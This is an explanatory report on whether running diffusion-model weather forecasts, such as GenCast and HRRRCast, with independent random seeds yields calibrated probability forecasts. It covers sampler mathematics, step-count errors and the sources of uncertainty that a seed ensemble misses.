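# Can Diffusion Model Forecasts Be Made Probabilistic by Running Independent Random Seeds?

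## What is the difference between a point forecast and a single random draw?

A diffusion model is a neural network that learns from many examples and generates new ones by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Diffusion models became familiar as image generators, and forecasters now use them to produce maps of the atmosphere hours or days ahead and to predict other quantities that change over time. Because the starting noise is random, one model given the same information about today can produce many different forecasts for next week. This report examines when a collection of such forecasts amounts to a probability forecast, which supports statements like "there is a 30% chance of rain". The answer depends on distinguishing a point forecast from a random draw, although the two look the same on a screen.

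### Point forecasts, probability forecasts and ensembles

A point forecast gives a single value, such as 18 degrees at noon, usually the mean or median of what the forecaster expects. A probability forecast gives a distribution over all possible outcomes. *Probabilistic Forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuss, 2014) states the aim of probabilistic forecasting as making that distribution as sharp, or narrow, as possible, subject to calibration. A forecast is calibrated when its probabilities match how often events happen, so that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Calibration comes first because a narrow distribution with wrong probabilities is overconfident.

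A point forecast doesn't indicate how much to trust it. *Machine learning ensembles*, an editorial by Rabier, the director-general of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), gives this as the reason weather services introduced ensembles. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, for the same place and time. If 15 of 50 members predict rain on Thursday, a forecaster can estimate a 30% chance of rain.

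Weather services built ensembles for some three decades before generative models arrived. A conventional weather model steps the equations of the atmosphere forward and returns the same answer from the same inputs, so forecasters have to change something to get a second ensemble member. According to ECMWF's *IFS Documentation* (2026), the centre runs 50 perturbed forecasts and one unperturbed forecast out to 15 days. To vary the starting state, it repeats its estimate of the current atmosphere 50 times with noise added to the observations, then adds "singular vectors", the patterns of disturbance that grow fastest over the following 48 hours. To vary the physics, it randomly alters 27 elements in the model's approximate treatment of clouds, radiation, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid to resolve.

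According to the same document, the noisy re-estimates alone do not yet give a reliable sample of the errors in the starting state, so singular vectors are still used. Even the established method's probabilities therefore have to be checked and corrected. ECMWF's user guide also warns about the unperturbed run, known as the control forecast. According to ECMWF's *Medium Range Ensemble*, users should treat it as one member among the rest, not as the deterministic answer.

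### How a diffusion model makes a forecast

*Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes GenCast, a Google DeepMind weather model trained on 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. In training, the researchers added artificial noise to real atmospheric states, and a neural network, the denoiser, learned to remove it. To make a forecast, GenCast draws a field of pure noise, which the denoiser gradually refines into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later, using the current and previous weather as a guide. GenCast then takes that state as an input, draws new noise and repeats the process, reaching 15 days after thirty 12-hour steps. For a diffusion model of this kind, ECMWF counts about 40 network calls per step, or 1,200 for one ensemble member's 15-day forecast.

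The noise comes from a random seed, an arbitrary number from which a computer generates "random" values by a deterministic process (*The Files are in the Computer*, 2024). The same seed gives the same noise. Some models use no other randomness. One is HRRRCast, an emulator of the US government's high-resolution regional forecast. In *HRRRCast*, Abdi, Jankov and colleagues (2025) ran it with a sampler (the procedure that applies the denoiser repeatedly) that adds no randomness after the start, and made their 3 to 10 members by changing only the initial noise. Rerunning such a model with the same seed and inputs gives the same map, apart from small differences between hardware.

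A single seeded run therefore looks like a deterministic forecast, since it turns one set of inputs into one sharp map and can be repeated exactly. But it is repeatable only because the seed fixes the random numbers. The choice of seed is arbitrary, and another seed would have given a different, equally plausible map. No seed serves as the control forecast either, and ECMWF notes that its own probabilistically trained system no longer has an unperturbed control. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025), on generative models in science, gives the standard interpretation of an ensemble member as one way the weather might turn out, not a prediction that it will.

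"Seed" can mean a training seed or a sampling seed, and papers often don't specify which. A training seed determines the random numbers used in training, such as the network's initial weights, so changing it produces a different model, possibly with quite different properties. Changing the sampling seed changes the forecast but not the model. WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google DeepMind system described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), uses both kinds of randomness, though it adds noise to a network without being a diffusion model. Several networks are trained from different random initial weights to represent uncertainty about the model, and fresh noise is drawn at forecast time to represent the unpredictability of the atmosphere. In the rest of this report, a seed ensemble means one trained model run on one set of inputs with many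 sampling seeds.

### Why one draw makes a poor point forecast

Suppose a storm will drop 10 millimetres of rain on one of two towns, with even odds, and leave the other dry. The mean forecast is 5 millimetres for each town. It misses by 5 millimetres in both, so its total squared error is always 25 + 25 = 50. A random draw from the true odds puts all 10 millimetres on one town. Half the time this forecast is perfect, and half the time it misses by 10 millimetres in both towns, for a total squared error of 200. Its average squared error is therefore 100, twice that of the mean forecast, even though the draw came from the correct probabilities.

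The factor of two holds in general. Let the outcome have mean μ and variance s², given everything known when the forecast starts. A fixed forecast f has expected squared error s² + (f − μ)², which reaches its minimum of s² when f equals μ. A draw from the same distribution, independent of the outcome, adds its own variance of s², so its expected squared error is 2s². In terms of root-mean-square error (RMSE), the more common measure, the draw's error is √2, or about 1.41, times that of the best point forecast. Averaging M independent draws reduces the added variance to s²/M, so the expected squared error becomes s²(1 + 1/M).

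| Forecast | Expected squared error | RMSE relative to a perfect mean |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect mean | s² | 1.00 |
| One calibrated draw | 2s² | 1.41 |
| Mean of 2 draws | 1.5s² | 1.22 |
| Mean of 10 draws | 1.1s² | 1.05 |
| Mean of 50 draws | 1.02s² | 1.01 |

Real forecasts can follow this arithmetic closely. McGibbon, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, ran nine-member weather forecasts with a model that takes in noise but is not a diffusion model. For nine calibrated members, a single member's RMSE should be 1.34 times that of the ensemble mean. At day 5 the measured ratio was between 1.33 and 1.35 in every field. The derivation does not depend on how a model produces its draws, so it applies equally to diffusion. Some evaluations also remove the extra s²/M before comparing an ensemble mean with a deterministic forecast. *Improving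 Ensemble CAPE Forecasts with a Diffusion Model Incorporating Aerosol Information* (2026) does this for forecasts of the energy available to thunderstorms. The correction requires the spread of the members, so it can't be applied to a single run.

Training on squared error pushes a network towards predicting the mean. In the storm example, it would learn to predict 5 millimetres for both towns, an amount that certainly won't fall. Over a whole map, this blurs the forecast. ACE2-ERA5, the deterministic predecessor of the model that McGibbon and colleagues tested, kept only 36% of the real variability of precipitation at the smallest scales on its grid, against 86% for the noise-driven successor. Several things changed between those two models, but when the team retrained the new one with squared error and no noise, its rainfall also came out smoother. Perturbing the inputs of a smoothing network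 does not fully solve the problem because, as ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* points out, smoothing also shrinks the differences between members, and the resulting probabilities can fail to match reality.

The error of a single run is therefore a misleading way to compare models. If the true outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 °C, a network that always returns the correct mean has an RMSE of 2.00 °C. A generative model centred in the right place but with draws that vary by only 1 °C scores √(4 + 1), or 2.24 °C. A perfectly calibrated model scores √(4 + 4), or 2.83 °C, the highest error of the three. Choosing the model with the lowest single-run error would reject the calibrated one. The error of a large ensemble's mean does not help much either, because averaging removes most of the effect of the members' spread, whether or not that spread was right.

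Abdi and colleagues report that the deterministic version of HRRRCast had lower RMSE than the 10-member ensemble on most variables. Having only ten members slightly raises an ensemble's RMSE whether or not it is calibrated (by about 5% if it is), so we could infer little about the quality of its probabilities from a modest deficit. The deterministic version was also blurry, and it scored worse on whether forecast storms were in the right neighbourhood, particularly for heavier rain.

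### Typhoon Hagibis

Price and colleagues illustrate GenCast's draws with Typhoon Hagibis, which made landfall in Japan on 12 October 2019. They started each forecast from a single ERA5 analysis, so its members differ only in their noise. Three members begun one day ahead show the typhoon's moisture field in crisp detail and nearly agree, while the average of 50 members is somewhat blurry. In forecasts begun 15 days ahead, the individual members are just as sharp, but the average is much blurrier.

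An earlier version of *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) shows the output of GraphCast next to these maps. GraphCast is a deterministic DeepMind model trained on squared error, and its single forecast looks like GenCast's ensemble average, blurry one day ahead and blurrier 15 days ahead. The later paper instead uses a deterministic model with GenCast's architecture. Its forecasts also blur, which suggests that the cause is the training objective rather than the network design.

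Where a mean forecast is blurry, the possible outcomes disagree. A single GenCast member does not show this disagreement, and it looks as sharp at 15 days as at one day. The uncertainty becomes visible only when other seeds are run. For Typhoon Hagibis, the members' tracks covered a wide range of paths seven days before landfall and a narrow range one day before.

A single draw has the advantage of being possible weather, which the mean may not be. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or the west, the mean wind is zero, and so is a wind speed calculated from it, even though calm will not occur. Each draw gives the correct speed. Price and colleagues found this pattern in wind speeds, which were biased well below the truth in GraphCast and hardly biased in GenCast. The mean is the better choice for minimising the average error in tomorrow's temperature,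 but an engineer asking how hard the wind might blow on a bridge needs the draws.

Hagibis was also a fairly ordinary case for GenCast, at the 55th percentile for position error among the cyclones of 2019. Still, it is only one storm, and its real track would fall inside the fan of forecasts even if the fan were too wide.

### A probability forecast in form, and a correct one

If the seeds are independent, the ensemble members are independent draws from the distribution the model has learned, and the share of members with rain estimates the model's own probability of rain. Independent seeds don't guarantee that this distribution matches the real uncertainty, so days with a 30% forecast may not turn out wet about 30% of the time.

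*PathFM* (2026), a paper on a generative model for forecasting several related quantities at once, splits the squared error of a sample average relative to the true expected value into the model's own error and a sampling error. Only the sampling error shrinks as the number of draws grows. Suppose a model has learned a 60% chance of rain for a situation in which it really rains 30% of the time. Ten seeds will typically give an estimate within about 15 percentage points of 60%. A thousand seeds will typically give one within about two points of 60%, so the estimate will still be about 30 points too high.

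Running more seeds cannot reveal that mistake, because all the samples come from the same model. Finding it requires comparing many past forecasts with the weather that followed.

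## How does a deterministic sampler turn random noise into a probability forecast?

A deterministic sampler adds no randomness after the initial noise, so two members of a seed ensemble differ only because they started from different noise. The denoiser is trained to minimise squared error, the same objective that blurs a deterministic model's maps. The sampler should still produce sharp forecasts, and 30% of them should show rain when the chance of rain is 30%. Both properties follow from what the denoiser estimates and the equation the sampler solves.

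### What the denoiser learns

Each training example consists of some inputs c, such as the current and previous states of the atmosphere, and the state y that followed. The training procedure adds random noise to y. Let s be the noise level, meaning the standard deviation of that noise, in units where the data themselves vary by about 1. (In the previous section, s² stood for the variance of the outcome, which is a different quantity.) The denoiser D receives the noisy state x, the noise level and the inputs, and training adjusts it to minimise the average of

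|D(x; s, c) − y|²

over many examples, noise draws and noise levels. The conditional mean minimises squared error, so a perfect denoiser returns

D(x; s, c) = E[y | x, c],

the average of all the outcomes that could lie behind the noisy state, given the inputs.

This average is blurry only when x contains little information about the outcome. At a very high noise level x is almost pure noise, and the best estimate is the ordinary mean forecast, which in the storm example was 5 millimetres for both towns. At a low noise level the storm is already visible over one town, and the average of the outcomes compatible with x also places it there. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2022), in *Elucidating the Design Space of Diffusion-Based Generative Models*, calculated the ideal denoiser for a set of small photographs and found that its output approached the average of the whole set as the noise increased.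 The sampler uses the blurry estimate only to decide which way to move, and never returns it as a forecast.

The direction comes from the score, the gradient of the logarithm of the probability density, which points towards more probable states. The density of noisy states, p(x; s | c), is an average of bell curves of width s, one centred on each possible outcome y. At the point x, the gradient of each curve is the curve's own height times (y − x)/s². Averaging over y and dividing by the density leaves the mean of y given x, which is the denoiser's output:

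∇ log p(x; s | c) = (D(x; s, c) − x) / s².

A network trained only to remove noise therefore supplies the score at every noise level, although nobody ever writes down the density itself.

### From the score to a forecast

To make a forecast, the sampler draws x from pure noise at a high level s_max. It then lowers s to zero while moving x according to the probability flow ODE:

dx/ds = −s ∇ log p(x; s | c) = (x − D(x; s, c)) / s.

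An ODE, or ordinary differential equation, gives a rate of change at every point and has no random term. As s falls, this one moves x towards the denoiser's current estimate, which sharpens along the way. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020) derived a more general form of the equation in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. The simple version here follows Karras and colleagues.

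The equation works because it moves probability in exactly the way that adding noise does. Noise spreads a density as heat spreads through metal, at the rate

∂p/∂s = s ∇²p.

If points instead move with velocity v, without randomness, their density changes at the rate −∇·(p v). For the ODE's velocity, v = −s ∇ log p, this equals s ∇²p, the same rate, because p ∇ log p = ∇p. Points that follow the ODE therefore have the same density at every noise level as real outcomes with that much noise added. At s = 0 no noise remains, so their density is that of y given c, which is the distribution a probability forecast should have.

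The argument needs the ODE to have exactly one path through each point. *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations* (2026) points out that work on generative models often takes this for granted. *Continuous Ensemble Weather Forecasting with Diffusion Models* (Andrae, Landelius and colleagues, 2024) shows that a trained model meets this requirement if its score is continuous and does not change arbitrarily fast as x changes. The paper's argument stops slightly above zero noise because the score formula divides by s² and becomes unstable as s approaches zero.

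### A fixed map with random input

For a trained model and a given set of inputs, the solver is a fixed function of its starting noise, so random noise produces random forecasts. Computers have long drawn samples from bell curves the same way, by passing uniform random numbers through a formula.

Suppose a forecast only says whether tomorrow will be wet, coded 1, or dry, coded −1, and the chance of rain is 30%. The starting noise is a single number, which the sampler moves along a path to one of these values. Only one path runs through each point, so paths can't cross and the draws finish in the order they started. Since 30% of the final probability sits at 1, the highest 30% of the starting draws must end there and the rest at −1. Each seed gives a definite wet or dry day, and the probability of rain is the share of possible starting draws that lead to it. Karras and colleagues sketch the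 paths for two equally likely values. The paths head almost straight for the mean at high noise, then bend towards one value or the other over a fairly narrow range of noise levels.

A global map has no such simple threshold. GenCast predicts more than 80 variables on a grid of about a million points, so each forecast step starts from tens of millions of random numbers. The share of possible draws of these numbers that lead to rain in a given town is still the model's probability of rain there.

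Andrae and colleagues build a forecasting method on this property. Their model predicts five weather variables on a coarse global grid and takes the lead time as an input. When the noise is fixed, the solver is a deterministic function from past weather and lead time to a forecast. They treat the weather as a random system in which many functions could describe what happens next, some more likely than others, so drawing a noise field amounts to drawing one of those functions.

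Their basic algorithm is short:

1. Draw one noise field for each ensemble member.
2. For each member and each lead time, solve the probability flow ODE from that member's noise, with the same initial weather.
3. Return all the forecasts.

Each new noise field gives a new member, and the solver runs don't depend on each other, so a computer can do them in parallel. Reusing one field across lead times keeps each member's weather continuous from hour to hour, but it also makes that member's forecasts correlated, which matters when deciding what counts as an independent draw.

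GenCast instead generates a forecast one 12-hour step at a time, with fresh noise for each step. Price and colleagues write the probability of a whole trajectory as a product of conditional distributions, one for each step given the states before it. Two members that share today's weather therefore differ after the first step, and their later steps are conditioned on different states. The whole trajectory is a correct draw if every step samples its conditional distribution correctly and the last two states contain everything relevant about the past. But a bias in one step passes into the inputs of the next.

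### Samplers that keep adding noise

Stochastic samplers add fresh noise during the cleaning steps, which might seem to make them more genuinely probabilistic. In exact theory they produce the same distribution of forecasts. Let t measure progress through sampling. A stochastic sampler adds two terms to the ODE's movement,

ε ∇ log p dt + √(2ε) dW,

where dW is a small random kick and ε ≥ 0 sets how much noise the sampler injects. The kicks spread the density at the rate ε ∇²p. The pull along the score changes it by −∇·(ε p ∇ log p), which equals −ε ∇²p, so the two cancel. *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as a whole family of samplers that agree on the distribution at every moment, with the ODE as the case ε = 0.

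Deterministic and stochastic samplers follow different paths from noise to forecast. A deterministic sampler always turns a given starting noise into the same forecast, whereas a stochastic one can turn it into many. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) stresses that the two are equivalent in their distribution at each noise level, not in their paths between levels. Only the endpoint matters for a forecast, because forecasters don't use the partly denoised states.

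HRRRCast, the regional model that makes its members by changing only the initial noise, has an under-dispersed ensemble, with a spread that averages about 0.6 times its error. Abdi and colleagues plan to perturb the initial weather and also to add noise during sampling, which they compare to the random alterations that conventional ensembles make to their physics. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because altering the physics changes the model's distribution of outcomes, while correctly balanced sampling noise leaves it unchanged. Extra noise could still widen HRRRCast's ensemble, but only by correcting errors in the denoiser or the solver, or by adding more noise than the score term removes.

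Karras and colleagues explain that a stochastic sampler's paired pull and kicks drive a sample back towards the correct distribution for its noise level, which partly undoes earlier errors. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower scores are better. With one way of scaling the noise, a stochastic sampler with 1,000 steps scored 4.79 and the deterministic one 15.41. With another, they scored 3.21 and 3.59. Adding a noisy correction after each deterministic step gave the best scores in the comparison, 3.51 for the first scaling and 3.06 for the second.

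Better networks make fewer errors for added noise to correct. After Karras and colleagues improved the training, any added noise made their CIFAR-10 results worse, although some still helped on ImageNet, a more varied image collection. Too much noise gradually removed detail and distorted colours. Karras and colleagues conclude that the right amount has to be found by experiment, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the choice of sampler as part of the modelling problem. The scores in these image experiments measure whether a large set of images looks right as a whole, so they don't show whether the members generated from one set of inputs have the right spread.

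### What happens with too few steps

The equations can be solved exactly when the outcome is a single number with a bell-curve distribution. Let its mean be m and its standard deviation 1. After adding noise of level s, the variance is 1 + s², the ideal denoiser returns m + (x − m)/(1 + s²), and the ODE becomes

dx/ds = s (x − m) / (1 + s²).

Its solution keeps (x − m)/√(1 + s²) constant. Starting noise with a standard deviation of 80 therefore produces forecasts with a standard deviation of 80/√6401, or 1.00 to two decimal places. The solver turns widely spread noise into draws with the correct spread, without adding any randomness.

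Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, use the version for many variables at once, where a covariance matrix Σ replaces the variance of 1:

x(0) = μ + Σ^½ (Σ + s_max² I)^−½ (x(s_max) − μ).

The starting noise is independent from one grid point to the next. Multiplying it by Σ^½ gives it the correlations found in the data, so neighbouring places tend to be warm together.

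A computer has to approximate the ODE in steps. Euler's method, the simplest, evaluates the denoiser once per step and moves in a straight line to the next noise level. In this example, each Euler step from s to a lower level s′ multiplies the distance from the mean by 1 − (s − s′)s/(1 + s²). For the levels 80, 10, 3, 1, 0.3 and 0, the five factors are 0.125, 0.307, 0.400, 0.650 and 0.917. Multiplying their product by 80 gives a final standard deviation of 0.73, even with a perfect denoiser.

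With one step from noise level 80 to 0, the standard deviation of the forecasts is about 0.012. Karras and colleagues note that a single Euler step to zero noise returns the denoiser's output, which at a noise level of 80 is almost exactly the mean. A thousand seeds would give nearly identical forecasts, all close to the best point forecast and together useless as a probability forecast.

The loss of spread in this example is systematic. The exact path is proportional to √(1 + s²), which curves upwards. An Euler step follows the tangent, which lies below the curve, so every step lands too close to the mean.

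Heun's method, which Karras and colleagues recommend, takes a trial Euler step, evaluates the denoiser again at the end of it, and then steps using the average of the two slopes. The table compares several methods on the same example with the perfect denoiser, including ancestral sampling, the stochastic method of the early diffusion models. The 20-step rows use the noise levels that Andrae and colleagues chose, which run from 80 to 0.03 with the shortest steps at low noise, followed by a step to zero.

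| Method | Steps | Denoiser calls | Final standard deviation (exact: 1.00) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Euler | 5 | 5 | 0.73 |
| Heun | 5 | 9 | 1.19 |
| Ancestral (stochastic) | 5 | 5 | 0.62 |
| Euler | 20 | 20 | 0.89 |
| Heun | 20 | 39 | 1.03 |
| Ancestral (stochastic) | 20 | 20 | 0.80 |

Heun's method is much more accurate at 20 steps, but with five steps it overshoots and makes the ensemble too wide. Adding fresh noise during sampling does not correct for coarse steps here, since ancestral sampling loses more spread than Euler's method with the same number of denoiser calls. That may not hold for other stochastic samplers, and fresh noise can reduce some of the errors that real denoisers make.

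Narrow distributions are even harder to sample accurately. If the outcome's true standard deviation is 0.1 instead of 1, as it might be for tomorrow's temperature compared with its usual range, the five Euler steps give 0.031, less than a third of the true value. The samples only settle into the distribution's shape when the noise falls to about the distribution's width, and the step from 0.3 to 0 skips those noise levels. The same sampler can therefore be adequate for a forecast ten days ahead but badly overconfident for one a few hours ahead.

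In the same example, the starting noise level must also be much larger than the range of the data, because the sampler starts from noise centred on zero instead of on m. From a starting level of 80, the ensemble's mean ends 1.25% short of m, which rarely matters. From a level of 3, the mean reaches only 68% of m and the standard deviation is 0.95. From a level of 1, the mean reaches 29% of m and the standard deviation is 0.71.

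The denoiser must also be accurate. If it has learned a variance of 0.81 when the true variance is 1, an exact solver produces samples with a standard deviation of 0.9, and taking more steps only brings the result closer to 0.9. Wang and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear model, too little training data can cause this kind of error. The denoiser treats real variation as noise in the directions where the data vary least, which pulls samples towards the mean. In images, those directions hold the fine detail. Larger networks showed the same tendency.

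### Fewer steps in practice

Each step requires at least one run of a large network, so researchers try to use fewer steps. Early diffusion samplers often took 1,000. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020) introduced DDIM, a deterministic sampler that needs no change to the training and produced good images 10 to 50 times faster.

DDIM is equivalent to Euler's method for the probability flow ODE. At each step it estimates the clean state D from the current state x, treats the remainder x − D as noise of size s, and shrinks it to the next level s′. The result is D + (s′/s)(x − D), which equals x + (s′ − s)(x − D)/s, an Euler step.

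Karras and colleagues reduced the number of network calls further by combining Heun's method with better-placed steps. They matched the image quality of three earlier deterministic samplers with 7.3, 300 and 3.2 times fewer calls, and their CIFAR-10 model needed only 35 calls per image. They found that errors at low noise degraded the images most, so their schedule shortens the steps there. In the bell-curve example, short steps at low noise also help preserve the spread of narrow forecasts.

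HRRRCast uses DDIM with 30 to 50 steps. If a sampler spaces N such steps evenly along HRRRCast's noise schedule, the standard deviation in the bell-curve example falls from 1 to cos(π/2N)^N, with the angle in radians. At 40 steps this is 0.97, a loss of 3%. The loss grows to about 15% when the true standard deviation is 0.1, and to about 40% when it is 0.03. Step error alone is therefore unlikely to explain a ratio of 0.6 for fields as uncertain as thunderstorms, but it might contribute for smooth fields an hour or two ahead. Rerunning the same seeds with twice as many steps would test this. If the spread grows noticeably, the original steps were too coarse.

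A stable spread would show only that the solver had converged on the learned distribution, not that the distribution is accurate. A sample can look sharp even when the ensemble is too narrow, so image quality is a poor guide to either convergence or accuracy.

### The same noise in different networks

The data distribution determines the score, which determines the ODE, so two well-trained networks should carry the same starting noise to nearly the same result, even if their designs differ. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues checked this by training two networks of different depth on CIFAR-10 and running the ODE in reverse, from 16 images back to noise. The two networks gave closely matching noise for each image.

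*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) extended this finding by comparing many models on the same 10,000 starting noises. Models agreed more closely when they had similar designs or differed only in their ODE solver. Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of network on each of two sets of 30,000 face photographs with no image in common. From the same noise, all four models produced visibly similar faces, closer to one another than to the nearest training photographs.

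Much of this agreement comes from the mean and covariance of the training images. A formula using only those two statistics predicted a good part of what the networks generated. When Wang and colleagues split the data so that the two sets had different means or variances, the agreement fell markedly.

These experiments used images, so they don't establish how closely two weather models would agree. If forecasting models behave similarly, running two of them with the same seed would produce nearly the same member twice, and pooling their output would add less information than the same number of independent members. Their agreement also wouldn't be evidence of calibration, because two networks trained on too little data can shrink their samples in the same way and produce similar ensembles that are too narrow.

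With a stochastic sampler, the starting noise does not determine the result on its own. *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (2026) compared two models that began from different starting noise. Their samples became almost identical within about 20 steps when both received the same sequence of injected noise, but the similarity stayed near zero when the sequences differed. To reproduce an ensemble member from a stochastic sampler, a forecaster must therefore fix both the starting noise and the noise injected during sampling.

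## Which sources of uncertainty does the spread between seeds contain?

All members of a seed ensemble start from the same estimate of today's weather and use the same trained network. An error in either shifts every member and adds nothing to the spread between them.

A forecast is uncertain for three reasons. Outcome randomness is the range of weather that could follow the exact inputs the model receives. Initial-condition uncertainty is doubt about those inputs, which are estimated from incomplete observations. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the network has learned the right relation between inputs and outcomes. Machine-learning papers usually call outcome randomness "aleatoric" and model uncertainty "epistemic". *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price et al., 2025) attributes epistemic uncertainty to limited training data and an imperfect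 learning algorithm.

The spread between seeds contains only the randomness in outcomes, as one network has learned it. GenCast separates this randomness from uncertainty about the current state. Price and colleagues write the forecasting problem as the distribution of the current state given the observations, multiplied by the distribution of future states given the current one. The diffusion model learns the distribution of future states, and the current state comes from ECMWF's conventional estimates.

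### A worked example

The law of total variance shows how the three sources add up. *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) gives the version for uncertain network weights, in which the total variance is the average variance within each possible model plus the variance of the models' means. Applying the law again to the starting state splits the variance within each model into two parts. If Y is the outcome, x the starting state and θ the network's weights, then

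Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | x, θ)] + E[Var(E[Y | x, θ] | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]).

From left to right, the terms are outcome randomness, initial-condition uncertainty and model uncertainty.

Suppose tomorrow's temperature has a total variance of 1 squared degree, and the three sources contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A large seed ensemble with a perfect sampler contains only the first source, so its variance is 0.6 and its spread is √0.6, or 0.77 degrees. The root-mean-square error of the ensemble mean is 1 degree, because all three sources contribute to it. The spread-skill ratio, which is an ensemble's spread divided by the error of its mean, is about 1 for a calibrated ensemble. Here it is 0.77, and adding more seeds does not bring it closer to 1.

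| What differs between members | Ensemble variance | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states only (deterministic network) | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Seeds only | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Seeds and trained networks | 0.7 | 0.84 |
| Seeds and starting states | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Seeds, starting states and trained networks | 1.0 | 1.00 |

The table assumes that any starting state or network the members share lies at the centre of its plausible range. If a seed ensemble's state and network were instead picked at random from their ranges, the squared error of the ensemble mean would grow to 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4, and the ratio would fall to √(0.6/1.4), or 0.65. A forecaster who can use only one starting state should therefore choose the best estimate over a random perturbed one.

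The same arithmetic can be applied roughly to HRRRCast, whose members share one starting state and one network and whose spread averages about 0.6 times the error. If the missing sources alone explained the low ratio, they would supply about 64% of the total variance, since 0.6² is 0.36. That is possible for thunderstorms, but a network that has learned too narrow a distribution would also lower the ratio, and we can't tell the two causes apart from the ratio alone.

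### Randomness from missing information

Outcome randomness depends on what the model receives, so it is not a fixed property of the atmosphere. GenCast's grid points are about 28 km apart at the equator. Two afternoons can look identical at that resolution even though a thunderstorm is about to form in only one of them. A network trained on many such afternoons learns a probability of a storm, even if a finer-resolution model could have told the two afternoons apart. Alet and colleagues likewise count processes that the data don't resolve as irreducible randomness for the model.

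Additional inputs can reduce this randomness. Price and colleagues found that GenCast worked better when given the previous state as well as the current one, as we would expect if the earlier state contains information missing from a single partial snapshot.

The spread between seeds also depends on how the training data were produced. ERA5 takes in observations in 12-hour windows, and the change from one state to another is harder to predict when they come from neighbouring windows than when they come from the same one. A model with 6-hour steps would have to learn a mixture of the two patterns, so GenCast uses a 12-hour step, which always crosses into the next window. The extra variation between windows presumably arises because new observations correct the old estimate. If so, the network learns some initial-condition uncertainty as though it were randomness in the outcome.

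A network trained on estimated states learns what tends to follow an estimate, including the effects of errors in that estimate. The spread between its seeds can therefore already contain part of the initial-condition uncertainty, and perturbing the starting state as well may count that part twice. The spread doesn't contain all of this uncertainty because the training targets are estimates too. An error that persists from one estimate to the next is in both the input and the target, so the network can't learn it as randomness.

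Finer inputs can also move variance from one source to another without reducing the total. Suppose extra detail would explain 0.2 of the 0.6 of outcome randomness in the example. In a model that receives this detail, outcome randomness falls to 0.4. But if today's observations can't determine the detail, that 0.2 moves to initial-condition uncertainty, which rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the total is still 1. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) likewise warns that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often can't be cleanly separated and mean different things in different contexts.

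Training on coarse data also changes how a model responds to errors in its starting state. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Lorenz 96, a set of equations in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. It compared networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times with networks trained on all the variables at every step of the numerical solver. The networks trained on coarse data forecast the slow variables with about one-seventh of the other networks' error, but small differences between starting states grew in their forecasts at about one-eighth of the true rate.

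Those networks were deterministic, so the experiment did not measure what randomness a diffusion model would learn. But it suggests that a model trained on coarse data can't turn tiny starting errors into realistic spread. If so, a diffusion model has to supply that part of the spread through its noise.

### GenCast with and without perturbed starting states

Price and colleagues tried several ways of starting GenCast's members. In the simplest, all members began from the same two consecutive ERA5 states. This worked relatively well because GenCast's noise made the members' forecasts differ.

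They got better results beyond the shortest lead times by perturbing the starting states. ERA5 includes a ten-member ensemble of data assimilations (EDA), which are noisy re-estimates like those behind ECMWF's conventional ensemble. The EDA members have half the resolution of the main ERA5 estimate and tend to be under-dispersed, so the team kept the sharper main estimate and added to it each EDA member's difference from the EDA mean.

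Adding smooth random fields to the EDA perturbations never improved GenCast's forecasts. The team drew the fields from a Gaussian process, which generates random maps where nearby points have similar values. The fields had a typical width of 1,200 km and affected five variables, including temperature and wind. A scale factor set their strength relative to each variable's usual change over six hours, and the team tried factors from 0.03 to 0.3. The fields reduced GenCast's skill at all but the smallest factors, though they helped the deterministic GraphCast at longer lead times.

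The contrast makes sense if GenCast's noise already produces much of the variation that the random fields were meant to add. GraphCast has no noise, so even crude perturbations could add variation that its ensemble would otherwise lack.

Price and colleagues also reran the final system without the EDA perturbations. The error of the ensemble mean and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) barely changed. CRPS compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome, and lower is better. The chart comparing the two versions covers a range of only ±2%. GenCast beat ECMWF's conventional ensemble on the same percentage of measures with or without the perturbations.

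The perturbations mainly affected the spread. The spread-skill ratio was generally closer to 1 without them for the first step or two, but closer to 1 with them from two or three days onwards. The researchers regard the early advantage of the unperturbed version as an artefact of scoring against a single ERA5 estimate as if it were exact. At a lead time near zero, an ensemble would score best if every member copied ERA5, even though ERA5 is itself uncertain.

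Initial-condition uncertainty may not be negligible even if the CRPS barely changes, because the CRPS responds weakly to spread. For a Gaussian forecast with the right mean, reducing the spread from 1.00 to 0.77 of its correct value raises the expected CRPS by only 1.4%. A missing source as large as the one in the worked example could therefore change the CRPS by an amount within the ±2% range.

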